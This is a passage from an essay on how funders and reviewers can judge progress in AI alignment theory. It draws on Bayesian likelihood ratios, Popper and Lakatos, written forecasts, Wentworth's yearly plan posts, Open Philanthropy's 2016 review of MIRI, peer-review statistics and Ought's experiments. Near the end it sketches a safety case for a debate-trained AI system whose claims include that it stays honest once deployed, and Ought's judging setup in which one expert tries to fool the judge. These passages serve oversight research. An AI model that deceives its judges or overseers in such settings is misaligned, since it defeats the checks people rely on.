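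*Withholding results as dangerous* leaves outsiders with nothing to judge. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because some of it might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Outsiders would have seen the same silence whether the work was going well or badly. Two years later MIRI announced that its leaders thought this research had largely failed. A group with a real secret can show it to one trusted evaluator. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code that lets it prove later that it had the result at the time, though not that the result was good.

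The last habit, *counting new theorems as progress toward use*, is the most tempting, because theorems are real achievements. A proof can raise the probability of the first link in the invented group's chain from 0.5 to 1. But the group is equally likely to find the proof whether trained networks are tidy or messy inside, because the mathematics is the same, so the proof's likelihood ratio for fit is exactly 1. A theorem that needs weaker assumptions is progress toward use, because those assumptions are more likely to hold. A funder shown ten new theorems should therefore ask which assumptions they removed.

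### Risky predictions and patience

The philosopher Karl Popper noticed something similar in Vienna in 1919, when he described to the psychologist Alfred Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority, although he had never met the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper later imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both men equally well, so neither man's behavior would be evidence for it.

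In the same year, astronomers photographed the stars around the Sun during an eclipse. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice as much as Newton's physics implied, and the photographs could have shown that he was wrong. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper argued that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to fail. In the arithmetic above, a risky prediction is one with a small number at the bottom of the likelihood ratio, like the engineer's 10%. Popper would have objected to that arithmetic, because he denied that evidence can make a theory probable.

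One failed prediction rarely refutes a theory, though, because scientists can blame some other assumption. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle looked there in 1846 and found Neptune on the first night, within a degree of the predicted place. Le Verrier later blamed the odd motion of Mercury on another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's motion without it.

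Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that people should judge a whole series of theories over time. He called such a series a research programme. Researchers in a programme refuse to give up a hard core of ideas but will change the assumptions around it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if those changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate known facts.

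By Lakatos's standard, the researchers who studied belief states in transformers made a progressive change when they adapted their equations to attention, because the new equations led to successful predictions. Lorell rescued a theorem by replacing KL divergence with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but he made no new prediction about networks. His change shouldn't count as progress in this sense, though it would be unfair to call it degenerating, because it was ordinary mathematical repair.

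Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young research programmes, which may need years before they predict anything. In 1815, for example, William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements were whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's atomic weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute him for roughly a century, until scientists discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two isotopes with nearly whole weights. Paul Feyerabend objected that leniency without a time limit never requires anyone to abandon a programme, because if it is reasonable to wait, it is probably reasonable to wait a little longer.

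Lakatos accepted that a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, provided she did not deny its poor record. He also thought that journals could refuse to publish her papers and foundations could refuse to fund them. The same terms seem fair for alignment theorists. They can ask for patience, but they should keep a record that their critics can read. They should also say how much patience they need, because a safety test can't wait a century, as Prout's idea could, and still be useful.

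### Support without experiments

Some physicists and philosophers think a theory can earn trust before anybody tests it. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and its distinctive effects are probably far beyond the reach of any experiment people can build. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid gave three reasons why physicists could reasonably trust it anyway. They had looked hard for alternatives and found none. The theory explained things it wasn't designed to explain. And earlier theories in particle physics with similar support, such as the one predicting the Higgs boson, had turned out to be right.

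Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger put the first of these arguments into mathematical form in 2015. Suppose scientists don't know how many good alternatives to their theory exist, and are more likely to find none when there are few. Then failing to find any should raise their confidence in the theory. The proof is sound, but the size of the increase depends on how hard people have searched. If only a handful of people are looking for a rival to an alignment theory, they will probably find none even if several exist, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their failure should barely raise confidence in the theory. Dawid relied on the track record of earlier theories to strengthen this argument, and alignment theory has no such record.

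His critics thought he was giving up too much. In 2014 the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk warned in *Nature* that physics would lose credibility if it stopped demanding testable theories. Carlo Rovelli works on a rival to string theory, so he did not accept that string theory had no alternatives. He agreed that scientists have always used arguments like Dawid's to decide what to work on, but denied that such arguments make a theory reliable, since many theories with this kind of support have failed.

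A funder can use Rovelli's distinction. In his 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth took it as a good sign that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had all ended up working on roughly the same problem of abstraction. That is a reason to think the problem matters, though a weaker one if the three had influenced each other, and it may justify paying somebody to work on it. It is hardly any evidence that natural latents are the solution, because the three agreed only on the problem.

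### Writing the forecast first

A group can prevent this by writing down, before the work begins, what result it expects, by what date, and how likely that result is if the theory fits and if it doesn't. For the engineer's check, the invented group could write that it will sort at least 17 of the 20 pairs correctly by the end of March 2028. It could put the chance of this at 60% if its assumptions hold in trained networks, 10% if they don't, and 25% overall.

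A sceptic can then object before anyone knows the result, which is much better than arguing about it afterwards. She may think the group would pass 40% of the time even if the assumptions were false, because a crude method would be good enough. That would cut the likelihood ratio from 6 to 1.5. It may even be best to let the sceptic choose the probability of passing if the assumptions are false, since the group has an obvious reason to make it low.

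A written forecast is more reliable than memory. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When later asked to recall their answers, the students tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened.

Medical research offers some evidence that writing down in advance what a study will measure changes what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment helped. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

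When the date arrives, somebody scores the forecast, usually with the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The group's 25% forecast would score 0.56 if the work passed the engineer's check and 0.06 if it failed. One score means little, but after 20 or 30 forecasts the group can see whether events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

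A good forecasting score shows only that the group can predict its own results. If it gave itself a 95% chance of proving each of ten routine lemmas and proved them all, it would get an excellent score without learning anything about neural networks. So a funder should look at the likelihood ratios as well as the scores.

Research takes unexpected turns, and researchers shouldn't have to finish a pointless calculation because they promised it two years ago. They can drop the checkpoint as long as they leave the old entry in the record, with their reason. A funder needn't worry if a group drops one checkpoint in ten, but a group that drops eight in ten is probably redefining success again. Whether a failure should also end the funding is a separate decision.

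### Wentworth's yearly posts

Few theorists publish anything as easy to score as Wentworth's yearly posts about his plan. He was setting himself deadlines before he began those posts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported his progress after six months, when he had planned to stop and re-evaluate. But a reader of his original announcement complained that it was unclear what would count as success or failure.

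| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | 2021 | Missed |
| The field agrees on its main questions and tools in about five years | 2021 | He had largely given up hope of this soon by the end of 2024 |
| Better than even odds that the plan works in time | 2021 | Still open, but he had lowered the odds to below 50% by the end of 2024 |
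| The whole plan takes about eight years, three of them for the core concepts | 2021, published in 2022 | Still looking for the next core concept at the end of 2025 |
| 40% chance that the field comes to work mainly on decoding networks' internal language within one or two years | 2022 | Unclear |

The 40% forecast is hard to score because Wentworth did not say how much of the field would have to change direction. Many more people now study the insides of networks, but at the end of 2024 he thought most of them were doing the wrong kind of research. Nobody else could have checked the original eight-year estimate, because he kept it private until he reported, a year later, that he was on schedule.

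In the 2022 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth reported that his theory had advanced considerably faster than he expected, while getting it to work in practice had gone slightly slower than expected. He called this "a potential red flag for theory coming decoupled from reality", though he thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

A year in which a theory advances but its practical work doesn't is a warning sign, because a theory that doesn't fit reality is easy to extend and hard to apply. Suppose such years occur 20% of the time if the theory fits and 50% of the time if it doesn't. One such year should lower a 30% estimate that the theory fits to about 15%. A second should lower it less than the first, because whatever slowed the practical work, such as a shortage of programmers, may have continued.

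Some of the apparently fast theoretical progress also turned out not to be progress. In the same update, Wentworth reported a satisfying proof that natural abstractions take a particular mathematical form, and he planned next to build the algorithms it implied. A few months later, *Natural Abstractions* reported that he had said the proof was wrong and had given an 80% chance that the claim itself was false. He deserves credit for stating a probability, but a funder who had counted the proof as progress toward use would have had to reverse that judgment before anyone had tried to apply it.

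In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth described how he and Lorell tried to check their theory against concrete cases. They talked through how the mathematics would apply to examples such as a solid object moving through space, which a program could represent in four ways. When an idea seemed workable, they spent a few days trying it on a simple simulation. Wentworth also hoped to turn their work on an image-generating network into a product "if and when" it succeeded, but he gave no date or probability. The resulting image editor did not work well.

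At the end of 2024, a reader quoted the 2022 warning to Wentworth and asked how hard the practical side had since been compared with his expectations. He answered that it had been about as hard as expected. That may be true of what he expected in 2022, but in 2021 he had expected algorithms within about six months. He added that he worried more about the opposite problem, that findings about today's networks will not apply to future ones.

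The same exchange showed why people should write down what counts as success. In 2022 Wentworth said that an experiment on a small image network "worked quite well". By the time of the exchange, he thought the disappointing results of 2024 were about as good, but he had set himself a harder goal. He wanted to move one person's head in a picture, rather than just move anything in a natural way. Raising a standard is more honest than lowering it, but anyone comparing the two posts would have thought the results had got worse.

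Wentworth showed that his optimism was falsifiable by lowering it. He had based much of it on the hope that the whole field would soon agree on its problems and tools, and when that didn't happen he cut his estimate of the chance of a good outcome to below 50%. He also estimated that he and Lorell would have to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. Written forecasts are meant to prompt such revisions, but this one was about other researchers, and no test of natural latents had a comparable effect on his stated odds.

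At the end of 2024, he made another forecast that he could have scored a year later. He thought the excitement about new reasoning models was probably overblown and that, if it was, an AI winter (a collapse in interest and funding) was likely within a year or so. No winter came in 2025. By his own reasoning, this should have made him think the excitement was more justified and that he had less time, because he thought that if the excitement was justified, dangerous self-improving systems were only two or three years away.

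The 2025 update of *The Plan* does not mention that forecast, and it gives no chance of success, dated target or planned product test. Wentworth lists what the theory still needs after natural latents, its first foothold. For example, he does not know how to fill in a system's small details realistically from only a summary, and he considers it a wide-open question how networks come to represent their surroundings. One commenter thought his progress did not match how close he had said he was.

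The pattern of 2022, with theory racing ahead of practice, no longer quite applies, because Wentworth is again stuck on theory, a year after his private schedule allowed for the core concepts to be finished. That is less alarming than a theory that keeps growing without ever working, and someone who is exploring can fairly claim the leniency that Lakatos recommended. But the next year will be hard to judge, because readers will struggle to tell whether he has found the next foothold if nobody has said what one would look like. He could have written one sentence giving, say, a 20% chance that by the end of 2026 he would find a general method that derives a simple gas law from the motion of the molecules.

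## What outside reviewers can and cannot judge

A researcher who writes down her forecasts still chooses what to forecast, so a funder may want the opinion of people with no stake in the work. For a theory programme, the funder usually gets this by sending a few papers to experts. The most thorough public example is Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, which is unusually informative because MIRI predicted the verdicts and both sides published much of what they wrote.

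### Different questions for different experts

Open Philanthropy assessed five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. All came from agent foundations, with four about logical uncertainty and one about computer systems that reason about systems like themselves. The selection favoured work by newer staff, which the funder had requested because it wanted to know what another hire would add.

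Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei served as technical advisers, and two of them read each of four papers. The funder also recruited eight external reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student) and assigned one or two to each paper. MIRI had not written up the fifth result, logical induction, and asked the funder to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda could make advanced AI safer.

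The emails reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) show that the external reviewers and the advisers answered different questions. The funder asked the reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to get, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computation. It told them not to consider AI risk. It asked the advisers how far each result advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of their opinion of that agenda, and then how much additional results of this kind would help with AI risk.

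This design is sensible because a professor of logic can judge a proof without a view on how people will build advanced AI, and her opinion of the proof is more useful if nobody mixes it with a guess about AI.

### Good mathematics, doubtful use

The best-received paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about a program that must check a proof that its new version is safe before installing it. The new version must later do the same for its own successor. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so the old version can't simply trust whatever a successor proves in the same logic. Fallenstein and Kumar gave each version a slightly weaker logic than the one before. A program that assumes $n+1$ enormous infinite sets of a certain kind can trust proofs that assume only $n$. They built this inside HOL, a logic used for machine-checked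 proofs.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the external reviewer called the paper an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer also warned that nobody had tried the method on a real self-updating program and that it might fail at scale.

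The advisers were also impressed, but not persuaded that the work mattered for safety. One thought it about as promising as other safety research. The other called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but less promising than usual, because advanced AI would probably reason by rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. Soares agreed about the rules of thumb, but argued that they probably won't work well if they approximate a kind of reasoning that doesn't work.

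Reviewers liked the other two papers with published reviews much less. "Inductive Coherence" gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them. An external reviewer pointed out that the algorithm's doubly exponential running time rules out any practical use. Soares replied that earlier ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all, so he saw a doubly exponential algorithm as progress, mainly because it was computable. The reviewer's criticism was correct, but MIRI had never been looking for a practical algorithm, as Soares said.

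"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. One external reviewer listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed answers and noted that some of them already allowed the delays to grow without limit. The other thought this was the only paper to consider unlimited delays. One reviewer estimated that a postdoc or junior professor could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two for a correct write-up, while the other estimated that a competent graduate student could reproduce them in a day or two.

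Two qualified people disagreed about whether the work was new, which they could have settled by searching the literature. They agreed that the algorithm was impractical. One of them also found gaps in the main proof that a non-specialist would not have noticed. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. Its advisers compared everything they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might support. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

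The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people developed transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years. Ten years later, that possibility looks much more likely than it did in 2016, because the most capable AI systems all come from deep learning. The advisers reached their judgment by combining a view about what the theory applies to with a view about what people would build, not by learning it from MIRI's proofs. Anyone can update the second view without rereading the papers.

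The funder gave $500,000. It had considered about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Many of its reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI early and in detail, it drew technical people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. The funder also doubted its own assessment, because so few people were clearly qualified to make one.

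### Scoring MIRI's forecasts

Before the reviews, Soares estimated the probability that each group would call each paper good, "meh" or bad. The table shows the Brier score, or squared error, of each forecast of "good". Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Paper | Reviewers and question | Chance of "good" | Good? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | External | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
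| Theorem prover | Advisers, progress on the agenda | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Theorem prover | Advisers, value for AI risk | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| Inductive Coherence | External | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Inductive Coherence | Advisers, progress on the agenda | 45% | No | 0.20 |
| Inductive Coherence | Advisers, value for AI risk | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Unbounded delays | External | 8% | No | 0.01 |

The seven forecasts average 0.20, slightly better than always saying 50%. The three external forecasts alone average 0.29, slightly worse than always saying 50%. One forecast accounts for most of the total, and the other six average 0.09. Seven forecasts about three papers are far too few to say whether Soares is a good forecaster. The advisers' verdicts on "Inductive Coherence" are also based on a single review, because the funder published only one of their two.

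The scoring also depends on a reader's judgement, because the external reviewers wrote in prose and never had to choose between "bad", "meh" and "good". This matters more if the score counts the probabilities given to all three words. Soares gave the paper on delays a 35% chance of "bad", 57% of "meh" and 8% of "good". Adding the squared errors, where lower is better, gives 0.75 if a reader classes its reviews as "bad" and 0.31 if the reader classes them as "meh". A forecaster who gave each word a third would score 0.67 either way, so Soares did either worse than a blind guess or much better, depending on the reader. A group that wants to score such forecasts should ask the reviewers to pick the word themselves.

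Some of Soares's remarks were more informative than the numbers. He predicted that reviewers would complain that the paper on delays ignored standard simplifications, and they did. One asked why MIRI had not simply used a well-known method that averages the experts' predictions, weighted by their track records. Soares answered that the paper contains an example built to make that method fail. But he had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect, and a reviewer said the proofs did not establish it.

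His least accurate forecast was that most external reviewers would not understand the theorem-prover paper. The funder had particular difficulty finding a reviewer with the right background, but the one it found understood the paper well, admired it and saw what it still lacked. Outside review of the technical work went better than MIRI had feared.

### "They won't be impressed either way"

MIRI had also warned that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made progress. If bad reviews are equally likely in both cases, they are no evidence of whether MIRI made progress. But good reviews would then also be equally likely in both cases, so MIRI could not cite them as evidence of progress.

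A weaker version of the warning can be reasonable. Suppose reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if there were real progress and 95% of the time if there were none. A funder who thinks there is a 50% chance of real progress should lower that estimate only to 46% after a bad review, but raise it to 80% after a good one. A group that gives such a warning should therefore welcome more reviews, since praise would help it much more than criticism would hurt.

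Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, explained the warning to the funder. He expected any idea people eventually use in a safe AI to have a simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think she could have come up with it herself. He thought difficult proofs were mostly a sign that researchers were still confused.

A solution often looks obvious once someone has explained it, and a reviewer then can't tell it from an idea that really was obvious. One way to check is to give her the problem a month before the solution, so that she can find out for herself whether it is easy. The $500 bounty for a theorem about natural latents did this, though nobody intended it as a test of reviewers.

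The warning is worthless if no amount of attention would be enough. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and spent about 100 hours on its agenda, which made him a much better test than a professor reviewing a single paper. Soares was surprised by how far apart their views still were, and blamed his own explanations. Halfway through, Dewey wrote a summary that showed they had often misunderstood each other. One critic still thought that attributing the bad reviews to a lack of understanding made MIRI sound more like a mystical tradition than a research group.

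Dewey could test MIRI's excuse that it was misunderstood by restating its argument until Soares accepted his version. Something close to this happened in 2017, when Soares called Dewey's new version a decent summary, but Dewey still did not find the argument convincing. Misunderstanding may explain part of the 2016 verdict, but much less of the later one.

By then, Soares had a better explanation of the disagreement. He thought that aligning a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than the advisers expected. He also thought basic research was more likely than they believed to change what kind of advanced AI people build first. Neither belief appears in the papers under review, so expertise in logic would not help a reviewer decide whether he or the advisers were right. A funder could have asked about both beliefs in an afternoon, before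 commissioning any reviews.

MIRI had a fairer complaint about which papers reviewers read. Soares considered "Inductive Coherence" and the paper on delays to be halves of one result. The first gives a method that respects logical relations between statements, and the second gives one that learns from statistical patterns. Surprisingly, the obvious ways of doing these two things were incompatible, so reviewers who saw only one paper had no reason to be excited. MIRI had also submitted a paper that Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of good external reviews, but the funder left it out because it did not meet other criteria.

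### One enthusiastic reader

Trying to reconcile those two halves led to the published version of logical induction. A year after its first grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the first grant's yearly amount. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The money was conditional on MIRI raising the same amount from other supporters, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017).

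The new review showed that the technical work could impress someone whose judgement the funder trusted. It was weaker evidence that the work would be useful, and the funder treated it that way. The funder remained sceptical of the research on balance, but was more confident that it had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in AI safety by then, so a large grant to MIRI no longer looked like a special endorsement.

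One expert's enthusiasm is weaker evidence if the funder consulted many experts. If each expert has a 10% chance of loving a piece of work that will never be useful, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten experts will love it. The funder had consulted a dozen people the year before, but about earlier papers, which is a reason to discount the new review somewhat but not to ignore it.

The critic who had complained of mysticism had also bet $1,000 at even odds that the funder's next evaluation would not be more favourable. He lost, and the winner asked him to give the money to MIRI. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million over two years, though its view of the pros and cons had changed little. The three grants total almost $7 million, even though the funder doubted the research throughout. So people who cite a grant as proof that experts believe in a theory should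 read the funder's reasons.

### Two reviews of Wentworth's theory

Soares, the researcher who called the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming, became a reviewer himself in 2023, when he published his opinion of Wentworth's work. He was a very sympathetic reader. He had independently come to hope that any intelligent system would share certain concepts, and he once questioned Wentworth throughout a trip that airline trouble extended to about 36 hours. A year later he still didn't understand the mathematics well enough to finish the review, so he published what he had.

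Anyone can check one of Soares's criticisms of Wentworth. Wentworth had argued that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. If someone offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, Alice refuses. If the next deal reverses their roles, Bob refuses, although each would have gained $2 from accepting both. Soares answered that capable traders would take both deals, or agree in advance to compensate whoever lost. By Soares's account, Wentworth seemed to change his mind during the conversation, after Soares restated the abstract claim as an example with Alice and Bob.

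Soares also examined a theorem about what information survives if someone repeatedly erases one variable and redraws it using all the others. He did not particularly doubt that it was true, but it applied only to infinitely many variables, and he could not find a version that was approximately right for a large finite number. He wanted a theory that could explain a concept like "window", and there are only finitely many windows. He considered this limitation fatal to the theorem as it stood, though he thought someone could probably repair it. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorems on natural latents avoid the objection because they apply to as few as two variables and state how errors grow.

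*Natural Abstractions*, the review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, came out the same year and was more systematic. Soares thought it was better than his own. The three reviewers separated what Wentworth claimed about minds and AI systems from what his theorems proved, and found that several of the claims still lacked a theorem. A funder could now see which claims had been proved.

These reviewers spent far longer than a journal referee would, and their most useful contributions were small and specific. A reviewer who can't follow a whole theory may still find an example where it fails. Her general lack of enthusiasm is much less useful, especially if she has read only one paper.

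### How far experts agree

Reviewers disagree in established fields too. Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel combined 48 studies of journal peer review in 2010, and found an average correlation of about 0.34 between reviewers of the same manuscript. If one reviewer's scores correlate with another's at $r$, the average scores of two separate panels of $k$ reviewers should correlate at

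$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With $r = 0.34$, this gives a reliability of 0.51 for panels of two and 0.80 for panels of eight. Open Philanthropy recruited eight external reviewers but spread them over four papers, so the verdict on each paper was about as reliable as one or two reviewers can make it. More reviewers would reduce random disagreement, but they wouldn't correct a blind spot they all share. For example, eight specialists in online learning might all wonder why MIRI hadn't used the standard method.

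In 2014, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS tested how consistent its reviewing was by sending 166 papers to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 26% of the papers. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35%, because the conference accepted fewer than a quarter of papers. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the experiment, looked at citations seven years later. Reviewers' scores did not predict citations among accepted papers but did to some extent among rejected ones, so the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best.

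Grant reviewers have a mixed record. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and two scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications. But all 25 had eventually won funding, so they may not have differed much in quality. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) found that scores did predict later results across more than 130,000 grants from the same agency, with a score one standard deviation worse going with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer related patents.

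Biomedical panels judge work in a field that already has patients, clinics and drug companies. Nobody has comparable data for alignment theory, because too few of its results have had time to be applied to a real system. An expert's opinion that a proof is wrong therefore deserves much more weight than their opinion on whether a correct proof will be useful.

Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to medical research proposals and found that the evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those closest to their own expertise. This somewhat supports MIRI's fear that reviewers would undervalue unusual work. But most unusual ideas are wrong, and the study could not show whether the low scores were mistakes.

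### Matching reviewers to the path

The invented group could have six mathematicians check its theorem, but their unanimous approval would only double the 1.5% chance that anyone ever uses the test. An engineer who works with large models might tell the group that the calculation is much harder to run than it thinks. If that lowered the chance that the calculation can be run from 0.4 to 0.1, the chance that anyone uses the test would fall to about 0.4%. A funder would learn more from a panel of one mathematician, one engineer, one person who studies the insides of networks and one person who decides which safety tests a company runs than from six mathematicians.

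Some current funders rely less on reviewers to judge whether research would be useful. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a research fund launched in 2025, invites proposals from fields including complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. It publishes problems in each field and explains how they relate to keeping AI systems safe. A complexity theorist can therefore apply without working out in full how her result would be used, and other complexity theorists can judge whether she is likely to solve the problem. Open Philanthropy also described the work it wanted in its 2025 request for proposals on technical AI safety, which covered 21 areas, most of them experimental.

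The fund's approach depends on the institute having chosen the right problems. The institute's researchers have tried to derive some of them from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe to use. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI system trained by debate. It depends on four claims: the system has become good at debating, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay honest once people start using it, and the setting can tolerate some errors. A theorem could support the second claim, but a critic who knows nothing about complexity theory can still attack the other three. The invented group could connect its test to a safety case in the same way, by naming the claim that depends on two models sharing a concept of honesty.

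## What a commercial product can tell a theorist

A customer can judge a tool by whether it does the job, without reading about the theory behind it as a reviewer would, and can stop paying if it doesn't work. Some theorists have therefore thought about turning their work into a product, mainly to have it judged by people who don't need to follow the mathematics.

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI model to read claims, and its engineers have built a detector that uses the model's internal activity to flag claims that look staged. When the company replaces the model, the detector stops working because the new model represents concepts differently, and the engineers have to label thousands of claims to build another. If the invented group's theorem applies to trained networks, a tool based on it should find the matching concept in the new model and carry the detector over without new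 labels. Suppose also that no existing tool can do this, and the group builds one. The company tries it on real claims and, after three months, either renews its subscription or goes back to labelling.

When the group sells a tool based on its theorem, it no longer controls the test. The theorem implies what the tool should be able to do, so the group can't switch to an easier goal. The company that buys the tool chooses the models and the claims, and it doesn't choose them to suit the theorem. If the tool failed, the group could describe the result as a partial success in a grant report, but the company would still stop paying for the tool.

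Strong sales are much more informative than poor sales. Suppose the tool has a 20% chance of selling well if the theorem's assumptions hold in trained networks, since many good tools fail because of their price or because nobody hears of them. Suppose it has a 5% chance if the assumptions don't hold, because some customers would buy it for its charts. Strong sales should then raise the group's confidence in its assumptions from 30% to 63%, but poor sales should lower it only to 27%.

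Payment also shows only that customers believe a tool works. The insurance company could spend years paying for a detector that misses the cleverest fraud. People who want more alignment start-ups admit that a founder who relies on customers is in touch with reality only through society's perception of it.

### Wentworth's reasons and Habryka's doubts

In 2023 Wentworth applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on AI risk, for money to continue his research and perhaps release products that would test his hypotheses. Oliver Habryka, who was evaluating the application, asked him in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* why he would build products instead of writing up his proofs.

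Wentworth had spent several years writing, and hardly anyone had built on his results or found errors in them. He hoped products would give him more useful feedback than comments did, and he was wary of publishing a theory that might be dangerous.

Habryka pointed out that a product takes a long time to build, and he did not see how it would lead to anything good. A product might help Wentworth understand the problem better, or it might be a striking demonstration that leads other people to adopt the method and develop it further. These aims call for different products, because a crude private prototype could teach Wentworth something, but a demonstration has to be public and easy to understand.

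Habryka also thought that publishing makes an author's beliefs more reliable, and that people working on these questions rarely reach well-founded beliefs without arguing in public. Wentworth agreed in principle and often found mistakes while writing things up, but he thought he could get that benefit in other ways.

Wentworth did not plan to spend time polishing products. He said that if he and Lorell were doing their jobs well, even crude products should do things nobody else could. He thought making money would be a very useful signal, but he didn't want to reorganise his life around a company.

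This standard is demanding, and one reader thought it might be too strict. But Wentworth did not name a task that a product would perform. Another reader asked for examples and guessed that the product would be an algorithm for finding abstractions in some field that needs good ones, but nobody answered. Until somebody names the task, the standard can't rule anything out, because a new program nearly always does something that older ones don't.

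A reader who had worked at a start-up warned that it is hard to build a product and do science at the same time. He would have been more optimistic if one person on the project knew how to do both, instead of two people relying on each other. He also wondered how Wentworth would win customers' trust while hiding the ideas that made the product work.

Wentworth told readers that he wanted the feedback to make sure he and Lorell had not lost contact with reality, not as a condition of funding. The test serves that purpose only if he would accept failure as evidence against the theory. He would find that difficult with a crude product, because he could always blame the failure on its crudeness.

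### Ought's experiments with people

Ought built a product after several years of experiments on factored cognition, its hypothesis that people can split hard reasoning into small, checkable steps. In late 2018, it ran seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten people each (Ought, 2018). In six of them, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person usually spent 90 seconds on one small piece of a question and could hand parts of it to others.

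The group needed at least an hour or two to answer questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes, so it finished only a few. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

In another experiment, people worked on mathematical programming puzzles in a relay, each spending ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. They took 281 turns on 40 puzzles, or about 70 minutes per puzzle, and solved four. Some of them could not have solved the puzzles alone, and some left bugs for the next person. Ought acknowledged that this made it harder to tell whether splitting up the work had caused the failures. Giving similar people 70 uninterrupted minutes on the same puzzles would have helped. The splitting would be to blame if they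 had solved 30, but the puzzles were probably too hard if they had solved only five.

In 2019 Ought stopped asking people to produce answers in small steps and asked them to judge answers that way instead. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku, and experts or AI systems might already be able to supply the answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a set-up in which a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read the review gave her different answers. One was honest, and the other was trying to fool her. She could ask up to six questions. The experts again gave competing answers to each question, and a different judge had to choose between those answers in the same way. The experts could argue however they liked but could not misquote the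 review.

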